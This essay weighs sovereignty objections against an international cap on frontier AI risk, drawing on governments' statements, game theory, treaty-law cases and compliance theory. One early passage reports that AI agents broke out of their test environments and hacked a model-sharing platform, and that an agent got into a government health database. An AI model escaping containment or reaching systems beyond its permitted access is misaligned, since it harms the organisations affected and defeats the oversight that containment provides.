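# Reciprocity and regime membership as replies to sovereignty objections against a common limit on AI risk

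## What is the sovereignty objection to a common limit on AI risk?

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these systems, and the harm the systems might do would extend beyond the companies' host countries. Some scientists, governments and even heads of these companies want states to set safeguards together. The most ambitious version is a common limit, an internationally agreed ceiling on the risk that any country may run with frontier AI.

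Governments that resist a common limit on AI risk often appeal to sovereignty, a state's recognised right to govern itself without a higher authority it has not accepted. In their view, each nation is entitled to decide for itself how much risk to tolerate in return for growth or military strength.

States could set a common limit on the risk itself, agreeing for example that no country's AI work may carry more than a one-in-100,000 chance per year of a catastrophe. This probability can't be measured directly, so experts would have to estimate it from tests and from arguments about how a system might fail, and they would disagree. Alternatively, states could limit a measurable proxy such as training compute, the total number of calculations used to produce a model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, built its draft treaty around a compute cap. Such a cap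 is easier for inspectors to check, because large training runs need large numbers of chips in one place or in linked places, but compute is only loosely related to danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so the cap would have to be revised. The choice matters for sovereignty because a risk ceiling would require outside experts to make a judgement every year, while under a compute cap they would mostly check whether states were following a rule.

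The sovereignty objection is that one state's AI is no business of another's. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, gave the UN Security Council an answer in September 2025 when he named three risks: the concentration of power in a few hands, the use of AI by malicious actors, for example to make biological weapons, and the loss of human control over AI systems (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). An epidemic that someone starts with a model's help will not stay in the country that allowed the model. A year later, Bengio warned the Council of a danger that "none can contain alone" (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026).

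The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) includes two examples. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Neither was a catastrophe, but in the Australian case an American company's system got into another state's data. People want a common rule because of this pattern, in which the country that takes the risk collects most of the benefit and only part of the harm.

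### What a state can lose

"Sovereignty" covers several things, and a treaty can reduce one of them without affecting the others. *The Sovereignty Wars* (Patrick 2017), a book about American disputes over international commitments, distinguishes authority (the exclusive and legitimate right to make rules), autonomy (the ability to make and carry out decisions independently) and influence (the capacity to advance one's interests and shape one's fate). Many writers use "autonomy" for something nearer to Patrick's "influence", so it is clearer to call Patrick's second category "freedom of action", meaning the range of things a state may do without breaking an obligation, and to keep "autonomy" for a state's actual control over what happens to it. For example, a state alone on a small island in the path of a hurricane has complete freedom of action but very little autonomy.

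Patrick's main illustration is a debate in Boston in March 1919 over whether the United States should join the League of Nations. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge complained that the League would give foreigners a say over American immigration and tariffs, which is an objection about authority. He also complained that its Article 10, a pledge to defend every member's territory, would take away the country's freedom of action. Lodge could not see how taking down a fence would preserve it. A. Lawrence Lowell, the president of Harvard, answered that this depends on whether one cares about the fence or the fruit inside it, because a fence around two orchards protects the fruit just as well. Lowell was talking about autonomy in the sense of actual control. The two men were partly arguing about different things, and the same is true of much of the present argument over AI.

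The political scientist Krasner (1997), in *Pervasive Not Perverse*, divides sovereignty differently. A state has international legal sovereignty when other states recognise it as a legal equal that can join organisations and make treaties. Westphalian sovereignty, named after the peace of 1648 that supposedly began it, is freedom from outside authority within a state's own territory. Krasner also describes domestic sovereignty, which concerns how authority works inside a state and how far it reaches in practice. A state can have either of the first two without the other. Taiwan has an independent government but lacks general recognition, while the Soviet satellites in eastern Europe were recognised but not independent.

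Krasner's distinction rules out one bad version of the objection. A government that signs a treaty is using its legal sovereignty, so it cannot object to a common limit merely because the limit is a treaty. A state does give up some Westphalian sovereignty if the treaty makes it accept a body whose rulings take precedence domestically, as the members of the European Union have with the European Court of Justice. It gives up none by only promising to stay under a compute cap, because that obligation places no authority above it. Krasner regards almost all states as "semi-sovereigns" by this measure, and gives the United States as the most obvious of the few exceptions. That may help explain why the objection is made much more forcefully in Washington than in Berlin, for example.

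### Three forms of the objection

One version of the sovereignty objection is that an outside body would have authority over a country's decisions. Someone has to set the limit, revise it and rule on who has broken it. If an international agency does this, citizens can no longer vote out the people who make the decision. This objection is strong against an agency that estimates each country's yearly risk and can order a laboratory to stop, but weak against a fixed cap that changes only when every party agrees.

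**The state loses freedom of action.** Any binding limit has this effect, however it is drafted, because it must forbid something. The open questions are whether the state gets something worth more in return and whether it would have wanted to do what the limit forbids.

A government may object that **the rule serves a rival**. It could fear this even if it wrote the whole treaty itself, because the concern is about its position relative to another state. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by the UN's scientific panel on AI that the United States has roughly 75% of the capacity in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. If a treaty capped training runs at a level both countries can reach, an American official might think it threw away a lead. If it instead froze total capacity at its current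 level, a Chinese official might think it made second place permanent. A government may also fear that its rival will gain an advantage by evading the rule while it complies.

### Who makes it

The clearest official statement of the objection came from Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who told the Security Council on 24 September 2025: "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". He said the way to a good future with AI lies partly in "the independence and sovereignty of nations". This is the authority form of the objection, with some appeal to freedom of action in his claim that over-regulation "stifles innovation". Kratsios also listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he said stand in the way of progress. Someone who doubts the danger has little reason to give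 up anything to reduce it, so part of the American position does not depend on sovereignty.

Accounts of that speech differ over one word. In the United Nations' press summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, Kratsios rejected centralised control "in" global governance, but in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, he rejected centralised control "and" global governance. Only the first wording leaves room for a looser kind of global governance. Kratsios removed the ambiguity at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, when he said, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), "We totally reject global governance of AI."

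Chinese officials also appeal to sovereignty, but for a different purpose. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, delivered in New York the day after Kratsios spoke, Ma (2025) listed "sovereign equality" first among five principles and explained it as every country's right to develop AI and to take part in governing it on an equal footing. The second principle includes preventing AI from becoming "an instrument of hegemony", and the third gives the UN the role of "main channel". According to the summary from the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025), Ma opposed using AI as a tool to maintain hegemony, and the word "maintain" suggests that some power already has it. Ma therefore accepted international rules in principle but objected to rules that a few rich countries write and that hold the others back. This is the rivalry form of the objection, combined with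 a concern for equal authority.

The two positions are closer on military AI. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in early 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on responsible military use, but the United States and China did not. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises an explanation by Jin Liang, a reporter for the Beijing Daily, that Washington feared rules would erode its lead and that Beijing feared they would entrench Western "technological hegemony" and expose China's security to outside interference. Jin is a journalist, not a spokesman, and his account of American motives is unfriendly. Still, it attributes the rivalry form of the objection to both countries over the same declaration.

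By late 2026, Washington had not changed its position on institutions. A White House official said that the United States would press the other members of the G20 not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). When twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, called for a global oversight body that September, the United States did not join them (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). President Trump called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). On 23 September, Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). On 19 November, at a meeting of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen,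 Trump said "we oppose any form of globalist regulation". *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) adds that he had repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the country back in its race with China, so by then the United States was raising the rivalry form of the objection as well as the other two.

The administration's rhetoric about danger had softened a little. In Shenzhen Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that need careful management, which is less dismissive than the phrase "so-called existential risk". The administration had also made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. At home it preferred voluntary arrangements. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release and, as Tanner and colleagues point out, expressly disclaims any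 mandatory licensing. A binding international ceiling would therefore restrict American companies more than this order does.

The Chinese government had become more active without changing its principles. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish its World AI Cooperation Organization. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China that September as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called at the Security Council for solidarity and for equal weight on development and security. None of this commits China to a limit on its own systems, and China can easily favour oversight in general while the United States is blocking it. At the same Security Council meeting, Russia's deputy representative took a position closer to Washington's,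 saying that states should decide on controls at the national level.

### Four replies and two games

Defenders of a common limit have four main replies. They argue that mutual restraint gives each state a control over its own fate that it cannot get alone. They add that states today exercise part of their sovereignty through membership in regimes, the rules and institutions by which governments jointly manage a subject such as the ozone layer. A state can also promise to keep the limit only while named rivals keep it too. Finally, parties to a treaty can use trade measures, such as bans or tariffs, to stop countries outside it from profiting by staying out.

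How well these replies work depends on what each government wants most, as two simple games help to show. In each game, two states choose either to restrain themselves (keep to the limit) or to defect (exceed it). A state's payoff is T if only it defects, R if both restrain themselves, P if both defect, and S if only it restrains itself. The numbers only rank the outcomes and roughly indicate the gaps between them. Each cell lists the first state's payoff first.

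The prisoner's dilemma has T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

| | Rival restrains | Rival defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| State defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If its rival shows restraint, a state gets 5 by defecting and 3 by showing restraint too. If its rival defects, the state gets 1 by defecting and 0 by showing restraint. Each state therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, so they end up with 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 each that mutual restraint would bring. Jin used the name of this game, the prisoner's dilemma, for the worry that an adversary would break a military AI agreement while others kept it.

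The stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, swaps the top two payoffs, so R = 5 and T = 3, while P = 1 and S = 0 stay the same.

| | Rival restrains | Rival defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State restrains | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| State defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now a state prefers to match its rival's choice, so its decision depends on *p*, its estimate of the chance that the rival will restrain. Restraint has an expected payoff of 5*p* and defection has one of 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better once *p* exceeds one third. If restraining alone would be a disaster, with S at −10 instead of 0, restraint is better only when *p* exceeds 11/13, or about 85%. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is better at every value of *p*.

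In a stag hunt, two wary governments may need only verification, meaning a way for each to check that the other keeps its obligations. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state gains by defecting even when it is certain of its rival's restraint, so a treaty must also change the payoffs, for instance by penalising whoever defects.

It is disputed whether frontier AI is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, and Bengio's 2025 list of dangers supports both readings. If the most advanced AI mainly gives a strategic advantage to whoever has it first, then T, the payoff for racing ahead while others hold back, exceeds R, the payoff when everyone holds back, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it mainly produces a system that nobody can control, a state gains very little by racing ahead alone, so T falls below R and the game is a stag hunt.

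## How can a binding limit give a state more control?

In both games, what happens to a state depends partly on its rival's choice. The first reply to the sovereignty objection starts from that fact:

1. Some outcomes that a state cares about depend on what other states choose.
2. The state's own laws do not reach those choices.
3. A treaty can reach them, because other states may change what they do in return for a promise.
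4. So a state that gives up some freedom of action can gain autonomy, or actual control.

Lowell's remark about the two orchards was a short version of this argument. Anyone who accepts that an AI catastrophe would cross borders will probably accept the first two steps. The third is a prediction about other governments, which can be wrong in a particular case. It therefore follows only that a state *can* gain control, and whether it does depends on the size of the risks and what the state must give up to reduce them.

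### An example with two programmes

Suppose that State A's frontier AI programme carries a 1% chance per year of a catastrophe that would hit both countries, and that State B's carries a 3% chance. These numbers are invented. If the two risks are independent, A's chance of avoiding such a catastrophe in a given year is 0.99 × 0.97, or about 96%, so A faces a yearly risk of about 4%. A's parliament has authority over A's laboratories, but even closing all of them would leave a 3% risk from B's programme. A cap of 0.5% on each programme would reduce A's total risk to about 1%.

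| Case | Risk from A's programme | Risk from B's programme | Yearly risk A faces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limits | 1% | 3% | 4.0% |
| A closes its programme, B carries on | 0% | 3% | 3.0% |
| Both keep to the cap | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| A keeps to the cap, B cheats | 0.5% | 3% | 3.5% |

Over ten years, A's chance of suffering a catastrophe is about 33% with no limits, 26% if A closes its own programme, and just under 10% if both states keep to the cap.

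The cap removes three percentage points of yearly risk. A could have removed half a point through its own law, and the other two and a half come from capping B's programme. In exchange, A loses the freedom to run its own programme at 1% risk instead of 0.5%.

To see whether this is a good exchange, put a price on it. Say the catastrophe would cost A $10 trillion, so that each percentage point of yearly risk costs it $100 billion a year on average. The cap is then worth about $300 billion a year to A. If the AI capability that A forgoes is worth $200 billion a year, A should sign, and if it is worth $400 billion, A should refuse. (Someone who thinks the catastrophe could be human extinction will find $10 trillion absurdly low, and will accept a much higher price for safety.)

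The argument also fails if B's programme was never very dangerous. With B's risk at 0.2% instead of 3%, A faces 1.2% without a treaty and 0.7% with one. But B was already under the cap, so the whole improvement comes from A's own restraint, which A could have exercised without a treaty. A gains only a guarantee from B that B's risk won't rise above 0.5% later.

If B signs and then cheats, A faces a 3.5% risk, which is a little better than having no treaty, but A has given up all the capability the treaty requires for a half-point reduction it could have had alone. If that capability is again worth $200 billion a year, A does better by signing only if it thinks B is more than 60% likely to comply. Cheating could even leave A less safe than before, because a programme that B hides from inspectors may be more dangerous than one it runs openly. If B's hidden programme carries a 4% risk, A faces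 about 4.5%.

The bargain is much less attractive to B. Its yearly risk also falls from 4% to 1%, but two and a half of those three points come from its own restraint and only half a point from A's. If a catastrophe would also cost B $10 trillion, B would cut its risk without a treaty whenever the forgone capability was worth less than $250 billion a year to it, and would sign only if that capability was worth less than $300 billion. The treaty therefore changes B's behaviour only if the value is between $250 billion and $300 billion, while for A the range is $50 billion to $300 billion. The state with the riskier programme gains less autonomy from an equal cap, and may want something else in return.

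This assumes that what A does alone does not change B's risk. If B is cutting corners only because A is ahead, A could lower B's risk without a treaty by slowing down. If B would instead speed up to take A's place, A has even less control by itself than the table shows.

### The *Wimbledon* case

In the *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923), the Permanent Court of International Justice rejected the view that a promise like State A's gives away part of a state's sovereignty, whatever the state receives in return. On 21 March 1921 the *Wimbledon*, an English steamship chartered by a French company, arrived at the Kiel Canal in northern Germany with 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for the Polish naval base at Danzig. Germany had declared itself neutral in the war between Poland and Russia, and the director of canal traffic refused to let the ship through. It eventually went round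 by the Danish straits and lost thirteen days. Britain, France, Italy and Japan sued Germany under Article 380 of the Treaty of Versailles, which opened the canal to the ships of all nations at peace with Germany.

Germany answered that a neutral's right to keep war cargoes out was an essential part of its sovereignty, and that it could not have renounced this right in advance. The Court disagreed. It accepted that a treaty restricts how a state may use its sovereign rights, but held that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". It also accepted that judges should read such a restriction narrowly if its meaning is in doubt, but found Article 380 clear. The Court's German judge, Schücking, dissented, arguing that Germany had not expressly renounced special measures in wartime (Permanent Court of International Justice, 1923). A government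 that wants an emergency exception to an AI limit would be wise to write it into the text.

On the Court's view, a state that could not bind itself would be less sovereign. The United Nations' *Law of Treaties* (1952) repeats the principle and gives protected states as a contrast. They usually have no power to make treaties, and the protecting state makes treaties for them.

However, the case is an awkward precedent for a voluntary limit, because Germany had signed the Treaty of Versailles as a defeated power. Philpott (2001), in *Usurping the Sovereignty of Sovereignty?*, describes Krasner's distinction between contracts, which states enter freely and keep only while the others comply, and impositions, where the weaker side has no effective say over the terms. A common limit between the United States and China would have to be a contract, while Article 380 was close to an imposition. Germany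 also did not gain any obvious control by opening its canal. The judgment supports the claim that a state can make a binding promise and remain sovereign, but not step 4, the claim that the state gains autonomy by doing so.

The legal scholar Koskenniemi (2010), in *What Use for Sovereignty Today?*, shows how far lawyers can take the Court's reasoning. Argentina devalued the peso during its financial crisis of 1999–2002, and several arbitration panels found that it had violated the rights of foreign companies under investment treaties it had signed. By the *Wimbledon* logic, Argentina's loss of control over its economic policy was an effect of its sovereignty. Koskenniemi objects that when lawyers use the word this way, it no longer indicates much about who decides, so a treaty can be compatible with sovereignty and still be a bad deal.

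### Binding oneself in order to bind a rival

A state can gain power over a rival by restricting itself. The economist Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, illustrated this with a house buyer who gets a better price by giving up the option of paying more. The buyer thinks the house is worth $20,000, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person to forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than $21,000, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

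That commitment works against the other party, whereas a limit on AI would depend on a promise, which Schelling treats as a commitment *to* the other party. An agreement needs such a promise whenever it leaves someone with an incentive to cheat. Textbooks list the right to sue and the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. Nobody wants to be sued, but few people would lend money to a company they could not take to court. Schelling also describes a kidnapper who wants to release a captive but fears that the captive will talk. The captive would gladly promise silence but has no way to make the promise believable, and may be killed as a result. A government whose promises nobody believes has the same problem, because its rival has no reason to give anything up in exchange for them.

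Schelling adds that the parties may have to write a bargain in terms of something they can observe, even if they care about something else. A firm, for example, pays its salespeople by sales because it can't measure effort. This is an argument for capping training compute instead of risk, since B will concede very little in return for a promise it can't check.

The social theorist Jon Elster wrote the best-known work on self-binding and named it after Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. According to Elster's chapter *Ulysses Revisited*, people bind themselves against passion, changes in their preferences and inconsistency over time. They do it by removing options, attaching penalties or delays to them, or staying ignorant of them. Elster once saw constitutions as a people's way of restraining itself. In the *Preface and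 Acknowledgments* to a later book, Elster (2000) reports that a remark by the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip changed his mind: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view. The Ulysses story partly fits it, because Ulysses also put wax in his rowers' ears to keep them from hearing the Sirens.

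Seip's remark does little to weaken the case for a treaty between rivals. State A wants to bind State B, and promises to bind itself in return. A might also, like Ulysses, want protection from its own temptation to cut corners, but the argument works without that motive. The remark is more troubling within State A, because the ministers who sign the treaty also restrict opponents who may later hold office.

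### Sovereignty bargains

Political scientists call the exchange in step 4 a "sovereignty bargain". Litfin (1997), in *Sovereignty in World Ecopolitics*, divides sovereignty into authority, control and legitimacy, and argues that states that joined environmental treaties lost some sovereignty along one of these dimensions and gained some along another. In the 1970s, many political scientists had assumed that the growing number of these treaties would simply erode sovereignty.

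Patrick uses the same term in *The Sovereignty Wars* for a state's choice to give up some freedom of action, but rarely authority, in return for influence over outside forces. One of the book's examples is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the United States gave up an entire class of weapons and gained some ability to restrain their spread, which it could not have achieved alone. The United States gives up slightly more as a member of the International Atomic Energy Agency, because it also has to abide by decisions of the agency's board.

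These examples show that even a very powerful state sometimes makes such a bargain. But chemical weapons were an easy case, because a country with nuclear weapons and a strong air force had little need of them. Many American officials think frontier AI is the most valuable technology their country has, so the convention is weak evidence that they would accept a similar trade.

### Is control over outcomes the same as sovereignty?

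A critic can accept the arithmetic but deny that it shows a gain in sovereignty. Krasner's list of meanings includes "interdependence sovereignty", a government's ability to control what crosses its borders, such as money, people, disease or pollution. Philpott denies that this is sovereignty, because it is a matter of power rather than constitutional authority. On that view, A was fully sovereign while it faced a 4% risk, and a treaty that cuts the risk to 1% makes it safer but not more sovereign.

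I think defenders of a limit should concede the word "sovereignty". The argument shows that state A can gain autonomy, which a government may reasonably value whatever it is called. This answers officials who complain about lost freedom of action, but not Kratsios's complaint about "centralized control", which concerns who has authority.

Koskenniemi gives a reason to care about authority even when the outcomes are good. In his example, a global corporation called Supernova can provide security and welfare far better than any government. It offers to raise living standards in Japan beyond anything the Japanese could otherwise expect, in exchange for sovereignty over Japan. Koskenniemi expects most people to find this a nightmare, because they also want to take part in deciding what "security" and "welfare" mean. If a state's autonomy meant only lower risk, the autonomy argument would imply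 that Japan should accept.

A compute cap is very different from Supernova, because state A negotiates the limit, its legislature approves it, and its own regulators apply it. An agency with the power to close laboratories would be much more like Supernova.

### The democratic objection

A treaty also binds people who did not choose it. *Recalling the Case for Sovereignty* (Rabkin, 2005) makes the democratic case against international authority. Rabkin, an American political scientist, accepts that states may limit even their power to make war, as they do in alliances and pledges of neutrality, but objects to giving an outside body the exclusive and final authority to decide when such a limit applies and when new circumstances have ended it. If the United Nations had final authority over security and failed to prevent an attack, citizens could not hold their own government responsible. On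 the traditional American view, the government that makes a treaty can also repudiate it, just as Congress can repeal a statute.

A fixed cap with a right of withdrawal mostly passes Rabkin's test but leaves a difficulty. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how Ulysses's shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, the one who ordered them to tie him to the mast or the one who later begs them to untie him. In the story the answer is easy, because the Sirens have bewitched the second one. But a later government may have a good reason to leave an AI treaty, such as its scientists finding that the danger is smaller than expected.

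Elster's chapter *Ulysses Unbound* quotes the philosopher Spinoza, who admired the Persians because even their kings could not repeal an established law. Spinoza cited the sixth chapter of the Book of Daniel, but that story also shows the danger of such laws, because King Darius signs a foolish decree, regrets it, and still has to throw Daniel to the lions.

Defenders of a limit can reply that a government also binds its successors by refusing one. If it accepts a 4% yearly risk of catastrophe and the catastrophe happens, later voters can't undo it. They can repeal a cap and resume training, although they may not recover a lead over a rival. According to reading notes on adambrown.info, the political theorist Stephen Holmes makes a related argument about constitutions, that inherited limits can protect democracy because they safeguard the procedures later generations use to deliberate.

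The natural remedy is a right to leave, or an expiry date that forces each generation to decide again. But the easier it is for later voters to leave, the less restraint A's present government can obtain from B, because a promise that A's next president can cancel in a week is worth little to B.

### Could a strong state get the same result alone?

A powerful country has other ways to influence its rivals. A could refuse to sell B advanced chips, threaten it, or pay it to slow down. Suppose such pressure would cut the risk from B's programme from 3% to 1% while A's stayed at 1%. A would then face about 2% without promising anything, and the treaty would lower its risk by one percentage point instead of three. Half of that reduction would come from A's own restraint. A state that can apply this pressure may therefore have good reason to refuse a treaty that a weaker state should accept.

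A state's strength also affects the terms of the bargain. In *Wimbledon*, the Permanent Court of International Justice compared the Kiel Canal with two others. The Ottoman Empire had to leave the Suez Canal open even to its enemies' warships, and nobody was allowed to build fortifications commanding it. The United States' agreement with Britain about a canal at Panama neither forbade American fortifications nor guaranteed free passage in wartime. Panama then granted the United States permanent control of the surrounding zone.

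Panama was a small new republic, unlike China, so the early nuclear age may be a better comparison. The United States proposed to place all nuclear weapons under international control when no other country had any. Rabkin recalls that the Soviet Union insisted on developing its own, and that Britain, France and China followed. American power did not stop any of them, but the United States also failed to get an agreement, so the episode is evidence against both approaches. Pressure may also make B's programme more dangerous if B responds by hurrying or hiding its work. The objection succeeds only if A can lower the risk from B by force or bribery, and it is far from clear that either the United States or China can do this to the other.

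### Limits that a majority sets

The argument justifies only a limit that A would choose for itself, given what it gets from B, not whatever limit a majority of states might vote for. Tightening the cap from 0.5% to one in 100,000 would cut A's yearly risk from about 1% to almost zero. At the earlier price of $100 billion a year for each percentage point, that reduction is worth just under $100 billion a year to A. But A might lose several times as much if meeting the tighter cap meant shutting down most of its AI industry.

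A majority might vote for the tighter cap anyway. A country with no frontier programme faces the same 4% risk as A, and any cap that works would lower that risk without restricting the country, since it has no laboratories. By this argument, such a country stands to gain the most control from a strict limit, but it has the least power to obtain one because it has nothing to offer in exchange. It could object that others exposed it to the risk without asking. That is a serious complaint, but it is about fairness, and a defender who relies on it is no longer arguing that the limit is good for A.

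Governments also disagree about how large the risk is. Rabkin points out that nations evaluate the same threat differently, depending on how exposed they are and what they can do about it. B may believe that its programme carries a risk of 0.1%, and so see a demand for a cap as an attempt to hold it back. The reply has to convince each government using that government's own estimates, not a majority's. This favours a common limit that each state must ratify, and that cannot later be tightened unless each state agrees again.

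## Does sovereignty now consist in membership in regimes?

Defenders of a limit can make the argument from control while accepting their critics' definition of sovereignty. *The New Sovereignty* (Abram and Antonia Chayes, 1995) instead argues that for all but a few isolated states, sovereignty now means being a recognised actor in the international system, which requires membership in good standing in the main international regimes. A country's airlines, for example, rely on common safety rules when they fly abroad, and its exporters rely on trade rules. A government that stayed out of all such regimes would be free to set its own rules at home but would have no say in the rules its citizens meet abroad.

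### How standing might produce compliance

The theory assumes that states tend to keep their treaties. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, admit that nobody can prove this. They ask how one would score Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. But they give three reasons to find the assumption plausible. First, officials are short of time, and following an agreed rule takes less effort than repeatedly recalculating the national interest. Second, governments spend years shaping a treaty to suit their interests, and sometimes change their view of those interests along the way. Third, officials feel bound by law. If the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system when no treaty forbade it, the United States would have made some limited response. Building the same system in violation of the Anti-Ballistic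 Missile Treaty would have put all cooperation between the two countries at risk for a long time.

Chayes and Chayes think that when states fail to comply with a treaty, the usual causes are vague treaty language, a lack of means, or the time that social and economic change takes. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because only governments test them. A promise to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30% is harder to keep because it depends on power stations and drivers, so the state needs laws, inspectors and money. A compute cap resembles the sulphur promise, since companies do most of the AI training.

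The resulting remedy is called the managerial theory of compliance. Each member reports on what it has done, and the other members and the treaty's staff review the reports. A member that is behind must justify itself to officials it will meet again on other business, and may get technical or financial help. The process relies on members' fear of losing standing. Perez (1996), in *Who Killed Sovereignty?*, repeats a story from the Chayeses' book about Richard Smith, the chief American negotiator on the ozone treaty, who told them that withdrawing an earlier American commitment on aid was the hardest thing he had ever had to do. Perez, a law professor who had worked in the State Department, doubts that shame is this powerful in every culture.

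*The New Sovereignty* rejects the usual search for treaties with "teeth", meaning sanctions, because sanctions are costly and governments seldom agree to impose them. Only major powers can impose sanctions alone, and they do so mostly against weak countries, which makes the sanctions look illegitimate. Sanctions also don't help a state comply if it broke a rule because it had no inspectors.

A regime of this kind aims for an "acceptable" level of compliance, not a perfect one. This makes sense for sulphur dioxide, where a country that cuts emissions by 28% instead of 30% still achieves most of the benefit. The standard is more dangerous for frontier AI, where one undeclared training run might cause the catastrophe the treaty was meant to prevent. The parties could tolerate small violations only if they had set the cap well below the level they thought dangerous.

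### Sovereignty as the capacity to take part

The international lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter (2004), in *A New World Order*, builds on the Chayeses and defines sovereignty as "a capacity to engage rather than a right to resist". In Slaughter's account, a state acts abroad both as a single unit and through regulators, judges and legislators who deal directly with their foreign counterparts. Each of these institutions could hold a share of sovereignty, with duties attached. Networks of regulators agree on standards that have no legal force, and the officials who negotiated them then apply them at home. The US Department of Justice, for instance, set up a network of competition authorities as an alternative to global antitrust rules under the World Trade Organization (WTO).

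For AI, this would mean that the American and Chinese agencies that test models worked together directly, each under its own government. That sounds much less threatening than a world regulator. But Slaughter accepts that some problems require states to give real power to a few supranational officials, and a binding limit on AI could require this too.

Networks also tend to become more formal. Daugirdas and Linos (2023) studied how some of the most admired ones had changed, including bodies that deal with banking supervision and money laundering, and interviewed a dozen negotiators and staff members. Many of the networks had admitted dissenting countries, set up or expanded independent secretariats, and obtained legal immunities for their staff. These findings give some support to an American official who fears that modest cooperation on AI will grow into an international organisation.

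### A description, an explanation and a definition

The idea that sovereignty is membership in regimes combines three claims, and someone could accept any of them and reject the others. The first is a description, that states depend on regimes and do much of their business inside them. The second is an explanation, that states keep their treaties because they fear losing their standing. The third is a new definition, that the word "sovereignty" means membership in regimes.

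The description of sovereignty as membership in regimes is hard to deny, but it does not show that a state should join one more, just as a company with many contracts need not sign the next one. It weakens the claim that international rules are incompatible with self-government, since the United States has lived under many of them for decades. It also fits the Chinese position, since Ma's demand for an equal part in governing AI is close to Slaughter's idea of sovereignty as the capacity to engage. A government that fears exclusion from rule-making gets something it wants from membership.

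Redefining sovereignty as membership in regimes does not help defenders of a common limit. If one of them told Kratsios that sovereignty now means membership, Kratsios could stop using the word and make the same complaint about centralised control. The new definition also gives the United States no reason to help found a regime, because a state cannot lose its good standing in a regime that does not exist yet.

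The explanation would be the most useful of the three if it were true. In a stag hunt, a rival's concern for its standing could give a wary government the assurance it needs, and in a prisoner's dilemma, the loss of standing might make cheating unprofitable. So the membership reply depends mainly on why states comply.

### Do states comply because treaties require little?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but deny that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. States choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect members to break. The paper illustrates the problem with a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed music teaching. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and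 fifteen in a district without cuts. She concludes that rehearsals are useless because the orchestras make equally few mistakes, but those in her district may have switched to easier music, Haydn instead of Mahler.

The important feature of a treaty is therefore its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues model two countries that each start with a tariff of 100%. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A cut of 5% is stable if the victim responds to a violation by suspending the treaty for two periods. Even permanent suspension cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

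The reasoning behind this is simple. Suppose that cheating brings a one-off gain of *g*, and that the treaty is worth *b* per period while it lasts. If the victim suspends it for *n* periods, and a state values each period at 95% of the one before, cheating does not pay as long as

*g* ≤ *b* × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ).

The sum in brackets is about 1.85 for two periods of punishment, and it never exceeds 19 however long the punishment lasts. If breaking an AI limit could give a state a lead worth more than 19 times the treaty's yearly benefit, even ending the treaty permanently would not deter the state.

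The historical evidence partly supports them. The American–Soviet interim agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing numbers, and the SALT II treaty of 1979 would have let nuclear arsenals grow by 50–70%. Most of the early cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. In trade, governments increased enforcement when they wanted deeper cooperation. Before the WTO, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. Under the WTO, a ruling takes effect unless every member rejects it.

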